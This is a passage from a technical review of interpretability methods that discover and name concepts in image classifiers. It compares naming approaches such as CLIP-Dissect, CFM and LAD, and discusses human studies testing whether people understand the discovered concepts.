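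There were very few dimensions that the raters could not interpret, and almost as many of these came from people as from the network. So in this experiment people and the network differed mostly in which properties mattered, as with texture and shape, and the difference rarely involved properties that people cannot recognise. But the method was bound to favour recognisable properties to some extent, because the numbers are restricted partly to make the dimensions interpretable, and a pattern that hardly affects which objects look alike would not get a dimension.

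The human and network tables of object similarity were moderately correlated, at 0.55. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues also paired each human dimension with the network dimension most like it. The correlations for these pairs declined gradually from a maximum of 0.80.

Even the well-matched pairs of dimensions differed in content. Both people and the network had an animal dimension, but some animals that scored high for people scored very low for the network. The network's dimension also gave high values to natural objects, cages and mesh. Its string dimension included objects that are not like string, possibly because they are thin and curved.

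The usual ways of inspecting a dimension had not revealed this. Before comparing the two sets, the researchers produced heatmaps, generated pictures to maximise individual dimensions, and edited the colour, shape and background of photographs. The results mostly agreed with the names that people had given the dimensions. A name such as "animal" can therefore fit the images that activate a dimension most strongly and still fail on others, so the sorting test should include images from the whole range of activations.

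The task may exaggerate the difference. Asking which of three objects doesn't belong prompts people to think about what the objects are for, whereas recognising an object at a glance may depend more on how it looks. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether human object recognition has a similar visual bias. The network was also given 13 pictures of each object, while people were shown only one.

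Part of the mismatch may arise because networks weight information differently from people. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that a network's size and design had almost no effect on how well it matched human judgements, while the training images and objective had a much larger effect. Networks represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects. A linear transformation of the activations, learned from human judgements on one set of images, substantially improved the match on two others. Because such a transformation only stretches and combines existing directions, this suggests that the networks already contain much of the information that people use.

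### Objects and their surroundings

An animal dimension that also includes cages and mesh may show another kind of mismatch. Photographs of zoo animals often contain cages and mesh, so the network may have merged animals with their usual surroundings. This is a guess, because animals and mesh could also share a fine, repetitive texture. Kowal and colleagues found a clearer case in a VGG-16, the concept "wheel on the road", which joins an object to its surroundings but can still be described in a phrase.

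*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a stranger relation between an object and its surroundings in DINOv2, a transformer. A transformer divides the image into patches, and in every layer each patch's activations can draw on those of all the other patches, not just nearby ones. The results therefore may not carry over to convolutional networks such as VGG-16.

A sparse autoencoder with 32,000 vectors, an average of eight of them active per patch, reproduced over 88% of the variation in the activations. The vectors were then ranked by their average contribution to the score of each ImageNet class. For several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the top three was an "Elsewhere" concept, which is active almost everywhere in the picture except on the animal.

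The vector seems to represent something like "there is a rabbit in this picture, but not here". It was active in the area around the animal, and covering the animal made that activity disappear. A heatmap of the vector would highlight the grass around the rabbit, and a reader would probably conclude, wrongly, that the network recognises rabbits by grass. Matching the vector to Broden's labelled regions could similarly mislabel it as "grass" or "wall".

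Other vectors differ from human categories in less surprising ways. The fifty most important for dividing a picture into regions all follow object outlines. Those for estimating distance fall mainly into three families, which respond to converging lines, to shadows, and to changes between fine and smooth detail, the last much like Schubert and colleagues' units. Hundreds are active only on registers, a few extra positions that do not correspond to any part of the image, and respond to properties of the whole picture such as motion blur or lighting style. People have words for all of these, but a list of objects, parts and materials would leave most of them out.

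Some pairs of vectors point in almost exactly opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts, or for vertical and horizontal lines. People might list the two as separate concepts, but in the layer they look like the ends of one scale. The autoencoder can't represent that scale with a single vector because it can only use positive amounts of each vector, so it needs one for each end.

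In the sorting test, people's success with an "Elsewhere" concept would depend on how the images are shown. If they saw whole photographs with the active region highlighted, they would probably work out "everything except the rabbit" after a few examples, and someone who had seen no examples could sort the images using that phrase. If they saw only crops of the active region, they would see grass, floors and bits of sky, and no phrase would separate these from the same grass in photographs without a rabbit. Methods that show a concept as a set of crops, such as CRAFT, would therefore make this feature look meaningless even though it can be described.

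## Naming discovered concepts and testing whether people understand them

CRAFT and similar methods return each concept as a vector with a set of image crops, and someone has to name it. Naming every concept in the largest dictionaries would take a person many weeks, so researchers use programs instead. But a program that picks names from a list can't pick a name that isn't on the list, which is the limitation that concept discovery was supposed to remove.

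### From images to words

In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues introduced MILAN, which writes a short description of what a single unit responds to. They collected human descriptions of the image regions that activate each of many units and trained a model on them. For a new unit, MILAN takes the regions with the strongest responses and searches for a description that is much more probable for these regions than for images in general.

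Suppose "an animal" has a probability of 0.2 given the unit's regions and 0.1 in general, while "a horse's ears" has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.001. The regions make "an animal" twice as probable and "a horse's ears" fifty times as probable, so MILAN would favour "a horse's ears". If it chose the most probable description instead, it would usually pick vague phrases that fit almost any image.

CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) names units without human descriptions. It uses CLIP, a model that links images with text, to score how well each word on a list fits each probe image. It then names the unit with the word whose scores rise and fall most closely with the unit's activations across the images. CLIP does the labelling that people did for Broden, so the list can be far longer than Broden's, but any mistakes CLIP makes end up in the names.

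The same approach works for discovered concepts, because it needs only an activation for each image. *S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a recent example, M-CBM by De Santis and colleagues. M-CBM trains a sparse autoencoder on a classifier's activations, then uses a multimodal language model to name the resulting features and label images with them.

A language model can name a concept in its own words instead of choosing from a list, but the name still depends on which images the model receives. The curve detector in InceptionV1 often responded most strongly to clocks, so a model given only the images with the strongest responses might well call it a clock detector.

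### Comparing vectors with words

Discover-then-Name, which Rao and colleagues introduced in 2024, chooses a name for each concept without using images. It trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image encoder. CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so the method can compare each dictionary vector directly with the vector of each word on a list and choose the word with the highest cosine similarity. This is fast, but it works only for networks that share a space with text, which VGG-16 does not.

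The method can also go badly wrong on specific concepts, as Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) show in *CFM*. They trained an autoencoder with 8,192 concepts on CLIP's activations so that a small group of concepts learns general features and later groups add the details. The vector of a specific concept therefore contains only what the general ones leave out. For example, if potatoes add (3, 0) to a two-unit layer and baked potatoes have the activations (3, 1), the vector for baked potatoes is (0, 1), which contains nothing about potatoes. In their model, the closest word to the vector for baked potatoes was "Inspiron", a brand of laptop.

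They fix this by adding the vectors of the more general concepts before looking for a word. One concept counts as more general than another if it is active in at least 75% of the places where the other is, with strong activations counting for more. After they added the vector for potatoes, the closest phrase was "baked potato".

As "Inspiron" illustrates, some word always has the highest score, a problem that also affected Network Dissection. A program could leave a concept unnamed when its best score is below a threshold, but someone would have to choose that threshold.

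### Choosing the names first

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* reverses the order with a method called Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), which starts from names and then looks for matching vectors in an unmodified classifier. For each class it works as follows:

1. A language model proposes 25 phrases of two or three words, such as "pointy ears" for cats. The phrases can describe parts, textures, surroundings or actions, but must not contain the name of the class. A filter removes phrases that are nearly the same.
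2. For each position on a grid, usually 7 by 7, a program draws a small red circle on the image. CLIP then scores how well each phrase fits the image with the circle in that place. This gives a rough map of each phrase.
3. The method rebuilds the classifier's activations as A ≈ UVᵀ, as NMF does. But it takes the amounts U from CLIP's maps and keeps them fixed, so that only the vectors V have to be learned.
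4. For a new image, it keeps V fixed and calculates the amounts from the classifier's activations.

In the earlier example with a wheel and a door, the patches had the activations (2, 0, 1), (0, 3, 0) and (2, 3, 1). If CLIP's map for "rubber tyre" has the values 1, 0 and 1 for these patches, and its map for "metal door" has 0, 1 and 1, the fit gives "rubber tyre" the vector (2, 0, 1) and "metal door" the vector (0, 3, 0). The language model supplies the names for these vectors, which come from the classifier.

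LAD's concepts are claimed to be more coherent than those of ICE, CRAFT and FACE because each one keeps its meaning from image to image. In the published examples, "maple neck" marks the neck in several photographs of electric guitars, while FACE's leading concept marks a different region each time. The photographs were chosen by a rule set in advance, which makes deliberate selection less likely. Still, these are only a few examples, and nobody has tested with people whether LAD's concepts are more coherent.

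There are more measurements of how the concepts affect predictions. The table shows the scores for insertion (how well the top concepts restore the prediction) and deletion (how much removing them damages it), with 25 concepts per class:

| Method | Insertion, 500 ImageNet classes | Deletion, 500 ImageNet classes | Insertion, 364 scenes | Deletion, 364 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
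| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.887 | 0.631 |

LAD did best on insertion and FACE on deletion, but neither measure tests the names. If the phrase "steel ladder" had produced the same map as "rubber tyre", it would have got the same vector and the same scores.

One experiment is meant to show that language matters. When ordinary NMF learned the amounts itself, insertion fell only from 0.973 to 0.942, but deletion fell from 0.902 to 0.507. CLIP's maps therefore seem to produce vectors that matter more to the prediction. This could be because the phrases describe what the classifier uses. However, CLIP's scores for the different phrases were fairly uniform before the fit, so the maps may have been almost the same. In that case, every vector would resemble the average activation for the class, and removing the top few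 would damage the prediction whatever they were called.

The rebuilding error is consistent with this suspicion. It fell only from 1.477 with 10 phrases per class to 1.382 with 100, so ten times as many phrases captured little more of the activations. Repeating the experiment with phrases from an unrelated class would help settle this. If "maple neck" and "tuning pegs" worked equally well for cats, something other than the phrases' meaning would be raising the deletion score.

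### The vocabulary limits the answer again

Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, name each discovered concept from a list of 20,000 common English words, the same kind of list that CLIP-Dissect uses. For each concept, they train a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors to separate the images that activate the concept from the rest. They then score each word's vector with this classifier and choose the highest-scoring word.

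A list of 20,000 words is about 17 times as long as Broden's, but each entry is only one word. In a test on pairs of handwritten digits, one concept Hill and colleagues discovered was "the top digit is 6", which they could identify because they had labels for the digits. No single word expresses this concept, and the nearest one, "six", doesn't specify which of the two digits is meant.

Wittenmayer and colleagues consider the vocabularies of two similar projects, one of them Discover-then-Name, often too limited for fine-grained concepts. They combined the 20,000 common words with several other sources:

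- words that people had rated as fairly concrete, from a list of about 40,000;
- fixed expressions of several words, filtered in the same way;
- the 40,000 most frequent words in a large collection of image captions from the web, along with common two-word phrases.

They also noticed that the sentence around a word affects the result. CLIP's usual templates, such as "a photo of a …", favour nouns, so they wrote separate templates for nouns, verbs and adjectives and kept the best score for each word.

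A longer list can describe more things but gives the program more wrong answers to choose from. "Inspiron" isn't a common English word, so it probably came from the web captions. Wittenmayer and colleagues acknowledge that their naming still needs improvement, especially for fine-grained concepts.

LAD's vocabulary is short but specific to the class. Its 25 phrases for basketball include "player dribbling" and "crowd in the background", which a general list of objects would lack. But the language model proposes them without any information about the classifier. ACE showed that players' jerseys mattered more than the ball, which LAD could report only if the language model's list included jerseys. In this respect LAD resembles a human-centred method, except that a language model writes the list.

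The three-word limit also excludes some features that people can describe, such as the contrast between fine and smooth areas that activates the units Schubert and colleagues described. M-CBM's free descriptions could express this contrast if the language model detected it in the images.

### Is the name right?

A name can be too narrow or too broad, and the usual tests detect only one of these faults. If a unit responds equally to horses and dogs but is named "horse", every picture of a horse activates it, so testing it only on horses reveals no mistake. The mistake is visible in the images that activate the unit, because half of them show dogs. If a unit responds only to horses but is named "animal", every image that activates it does show an animal, so the mistake appears only when the unit is tested on other animals.

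CoSy (Kopf et al., 2024) tests a unit's name by having an image generator produce pictures from it. If the name is good, these pictures should activate the unit more strongly than a set of ordinary images does. Kopf and colleagues found considerable differences in quality between naming methods. CoSy can show that "animal" is too broad, because most of the generated animals would leave the unit inactive, but it would give "horse" a high score. The score also depends on the generator, which may draw some things badly or in an unusual style.

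Hill and colleagues tested whether the names given to discovered concepts fit the images that activate them. Their model starts from 55 broad concepts on ImageNet, such as "vehicle", and a sparse autoencoder splits these into narrower ones. Twenty people saw images that activated a narrower concept and were asked whether each image showed the named concept, such as "ships". They said yes in 54.8% of 445 cases, no in 38.7%, and were unsure in the rest. For images chosen at random from ImageNet, they said yes in 0.9% of cases.

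The names are clearly better than chance, but the comparison is easy because a random photograph rarely shows a ship. Photographs of other vehicles would have made a harder test, and would show whether the name separates the narrower concept from the rest of the broad one. The participants were mostly students, colleagues, friends and family of the researchers. Neither the easy comparison nor the choice of participants seems to explain the 38.7%, which means that a reader who assumed "ships" described every image would be wrong about nearly two in five of them.

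The study also asked people whether the narrower concept was an example of the broad one. They agreed in 67.9% of cases, including those where they thought the two were the same, and in 4.0% when the name was a random word. A name can pass this test without fitting the images, because "ships" is an example of "vehicle" whatever the concept responds to.

When data has detailed labels, researchers can withhold some of them and check whether the discovered concepts recover them. For example, Hill and colleagues trained a model with the label "contains vegetables" on artificial pictures of kitchens, then checked whether a discovered concept matched the narrower label "contains onions". Across five datasets, the matching concepts had average AUCs between 0.85 and 0.93, where guessing gives 0.5. The averages exclude every discovered concept without a match above 0.7, so they don't show how many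 concepts were meaningless.

Wittenmayer and colleagues tested their concept names with both people and a language model. They asked annotators on an online platform to describe each concept in one or two words, and measured how close these words were in meaning to the automatic name. The automatic names were closer than names drawn at random from the same set, with a p-value far below the usual thresholds, but this comparison doesn't measure how often a name is right.

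They then gave the language model photographs with the names of the ten strongest concepts in each, and asked whether each concept was present. To correct for names that fit many pictures, they compared the results with those for random names from the same method:

| Method | Gain in accuracy over random names (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| CFM | 42.8 |
| Matryoshka sparse autoencoder | 26.2 |
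| Discover-then-Name | 20.4 |

This test uses the whole image, not just the region where the concept is active. A concept that responds to tabletops but is named "cup" therefore passes whenever there is a cup on the table. CFM's concepts are localized in the image, so one could show the judge only the active region.

A name is also useful if someone can act on it. Xiang and colleagues trained a model to write descriptions that distinguish an image from others, and applied it to photographs of skin lesions. In this collection, coloured calibration patches appear next to benign lesions, so a classifier can learn to treat a patch as evidence that a lesion is harmless. The patches appeared in the model's descriptions, which the researchers used to find the affected training images. Of the images they flagged, 95.5% had a patch, and they found 83.4% of all images with one.

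Removing the flagged images and retraining the last step of the classifier reduced the error rate that patches caused on malignant lesions from 74.9% to 59.9%. The improvement was only partial, perhaps because a sixth of the patch images remained in the training set. These descriptions come from the photographs, not from the classifier's activations, so the method finds patterns in the data that a classifier might use. Only the retraining shows that this classifier did use them.

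### Do people see what the concept has in common?

A person can understand a concept without being able to name it, so several studies leave out names. Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE with an intruder task. Thirty people saw six image segments at a time, five from one concept and one from elsewhere, and picked the one that did not belong. They were right 99% of the time on the fifteen questions that used discovered concepts and 97% of the time on the fifteen that used hand-labelled concepts from Broden. Guessing would give 17%.

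Both scores were close to the maximum, so the task was too easy to show which kind of concept is clearer. The result does show that ACE's clusters look coherent, but it doesn't apply to the many segments that ACE discards.

The same people also described discovered concepts in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word for a concept or a synonym of it, and 77% used one of the two most common words. For one set of images, 19 people chose "human" or "person" and 8 chose "face" or "head". People also disagree about where a concept begins and ends, so part of the disagreement over automatic names may not come from the programs.

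The CRAFT study made the intruder task harder by taking the intruder from another concept of the same class. Participants had to find it among five crops, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The 36 participants with machine learning experience found the intruder about 70% of the time for ordinary concepts and 75% for the sub-concepts from earlier layers. The 37 without experience found it about 61% and 67% of the time. The improvement was statistically significant only for the group without experience, and only just. This is weaker support for splitting concepts than the choice task described earlier, in which people clearly preferred the sub-concepts.

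They also measured whether the explanations are useful. Participants studied a network's predictions, some with explanations and some without, and then predicted its answers for new images. CRAFT significantly improved their predictions in two of the three scenarios. This test is more demanding than finding an intruder, because a concept can look coherent and still not help people predict the network's answer.

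In 2024, Colin and colleagues compared single units with sparse combinations of units in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, using three experiments with a total of 560 participants. Participants learned from example images what a feature responds to and then judged which new images would activate it, much as in the first step of the sorting test proposed in the previous section. The combinations were easier to understand than the units, especially in deeper layers, and contributed more to the network's decisions. This is good evidence for looking at directions instead of single units, though the experiments didn't test whether people could put what they learned into words.

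Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, ran a similar test on a method that doesn't use words. DisParQ learns 1,024 concepts from the activations of DINOv2, uses at most 16 of them per image and assigns each location to exactly one. The researchers tested 120 participants on concepts from DisParQ, CFM and PIP-Net, an older method that learns typical image patches. After seeing examples of a concept, participants had to pick which of four regions in a new image matched it.

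| Method | Matched to the right region | Share who knew the answer, if the rest guessed |
|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69% | 59% |
| PIP-Net | 60% | 47% |
| CFM | 53% | 37% |

The last column corrects for guessing, which would be right a quarter of the time. For DisParQ, the corrected score is (69 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 0.59. So even with the best method, people could not reliably recognise about four in ten concepts in a new image.

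Participants also rated how consistently each concept captured the same part of an object, and DisParQ again scored highest. The ranking may partly reflect the underlying networks, since CFM uses CLIP and the other two methods use DINOv2. Regions that never overlap may also be easier to match. The images came from collections of birds, cars and objects with labelled parts, which suits a method designed to find parts.

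In CFM's study, five people rated the consistency of each of about 900 concepts on a five-point scale, and more than half of the ratings were "mostly" or "completely" consistent. Wittenmayer and colleagues removed careless answers by excluding participants who had given high ratings to sets of randomly chosen images. Because the random sets were used to exclude participants, they can't also serve as an independent baseline. Compared with the 53% in DisParQ's study, the result suggests that seeing a common theme in five examples is easier than using it to find the concept elsewhere, although the two studies used different images.

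### Clear concepts and faithful ones

*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) introduces HU-MCD, a method that favours concepts people can easily understand. Like ACE, it cuts images into segments, but it uses the Segment Anything Model, whose segments tend to follow whole objects and their parts. It also changes how the classifier processes each segment, to reduce the disturbance from the masked surroundings. In tests, people found its concepts easier to understand than those of earlier methods. HU-MCD measures completeness, which is how much of the classifier its concepts explain.

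The drawback is that the segments produced by Segment Anything limit what can become a concept. Kowal and colleagues' "wheel on the road" concept crosses the boundary between two objects, and the "Elsewhere" concepts in DINOv2 cover everything except one object. A method that starts from segments would probably return separate wheel and road concepts, which are clearer but don't match what the network represents. A completeness score can show that something is missing, but not what it is.

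LAD and FACE show the same conflict. FACE can choose any vectors that preserve the prediction, including ones nobody can interpret, and its deletion scores on ImageNet and the scenes were higher than LAD's. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* describes LAD's lower scores as an intended tradeoff for having names. With 50 phrases per class instead of 25, LAD's deletion score on ImageNet rose to 0.953, slightly above FACE's score with 25 concepts, but most of the study's 125 participants were unwilling to read a list of 50.

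Colin and colleagues found that combinations of units were both easier to understand and more important to the network than single units, so these two goals don't have to conflict. People may understand a feature better because it represents one thing instead of several. The goals conflict when a method imposes a human category, such as a segment or a phrase, that the network doesn't use.

In that case, a name can make a concept look more clear-cut than it is. In LAD's results on photographs of skin lesions, for example, the concepts for melanoma included "surrounding redness" and "scaly patches", which sound like things a dermatologist might look for. But the heatmaps fell on the margin of the lesion and the skin next to it. For a mole, "irregular shape" formed a ring while the pigmented centre stayed inactive. Removing the concepts had much less effect than it did for photographs of the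 retina, with deletion scores of 0.418 and 0.954. The classifier was apparently using the texture inside the lesion, which the named concepts barely covered, so the names alone would mislead a reader into thinking that it relies on the same features as a doctor.

The names were even less reliable for a vision transformer. LAD's concept "cold blooded" for crocodiles was active on the surrounding rock and water, and "large ears" covered the whole head of an elephant. The language model proposed "cold blooded" because it fits crocodiles, and the method then had to give the phrase a vector, even though a photograph can't show that an animal is cold-blooded. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* reports this as a negative result. The reconstructed activations still gave the same prediction as the original ones 98% of the time, so checking only this agreement would not have revealed the problem.

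People's preferences can't reveal such problems either. Xiang and colleagues showed people the concept lists that their model wrote for 39 images before and after training, and people preferred the trained model's lists 96.4% of the time. Neither set of lists came from a classifier's activations, so people can strongly prefer a list that doesn't explain any classifier. A high rating for an explanation method may therefore reflect how well its words fit the picture.

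Publishing each name with the evidence for it, such as the share of activating images that people agree it describes, would help readers judge how far to trust it. A name could be given as "ships (people agreed for 55% of images)", for example. As in the sorting test, the images should come from the whole range of activations.

### Would new words help?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed a more radical solution, inventing new words, in their 2025 position paper *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary*. They start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and conclude that existing words can't adequately describe a machine's. The new words would name both machine concepts that people need to learn and human concepts that they want to teach machines. A good new word should be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to convey something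 precise.

Their evidence comes from language models. They added a new word to a model's vocabulary and trained only the vector for that word. One such word made the model follow instructions about the length of its answers, and another made its answers more varied. This shows that a new word can be used to control a model. But people already understand length and variety, so the experiments taught human concepts to a machine. For an image classifier, the difficulty is teaching people what the network represents.

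Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn concepts found in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. They extracted concepts as vectors from the network's activations and kept those that were absent from human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves. All four did better when they tried again on new positions.

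The study had only four players, and some of their improvement could have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. Still, it suggests that experts can learn something new from a network's concepts. Because the players learned from examples, without any new words, the study gives more support to the idea that people can acquire machine concepts than to the idea that they need new vocabulary to do so.

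One objection to inventing new words is that existing words can be combined to describe far more than a dictionary lists. A phrase made of ordinary words was enough for the feature that Schubert and colleagues found. The limits of Broden, of 20,000 common words and of three-word phrases come from using lists, not from language itself. Before inventing a word, researchers should check that no reasonable phrase works, which the sorting test could show.

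Another objection is that a word is worth learning only if it refers to something stable. Two runs of the same sparse autoencoder can return quite different concepts, so a word coined for a concept from the first run might refer to nothing in the second. The number of words is also a problem, since CFM has 8,192 concepts and nobody will learn thousands of new words to read the explanations of one network.

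These objections don't rule out coining a few new words. Schubert and colleagues coined the name "high-low frequency detectors", which made it easier to describe the search for such units in other networks and to compare the results. The name was useful because they had already worked out what the units respond to.
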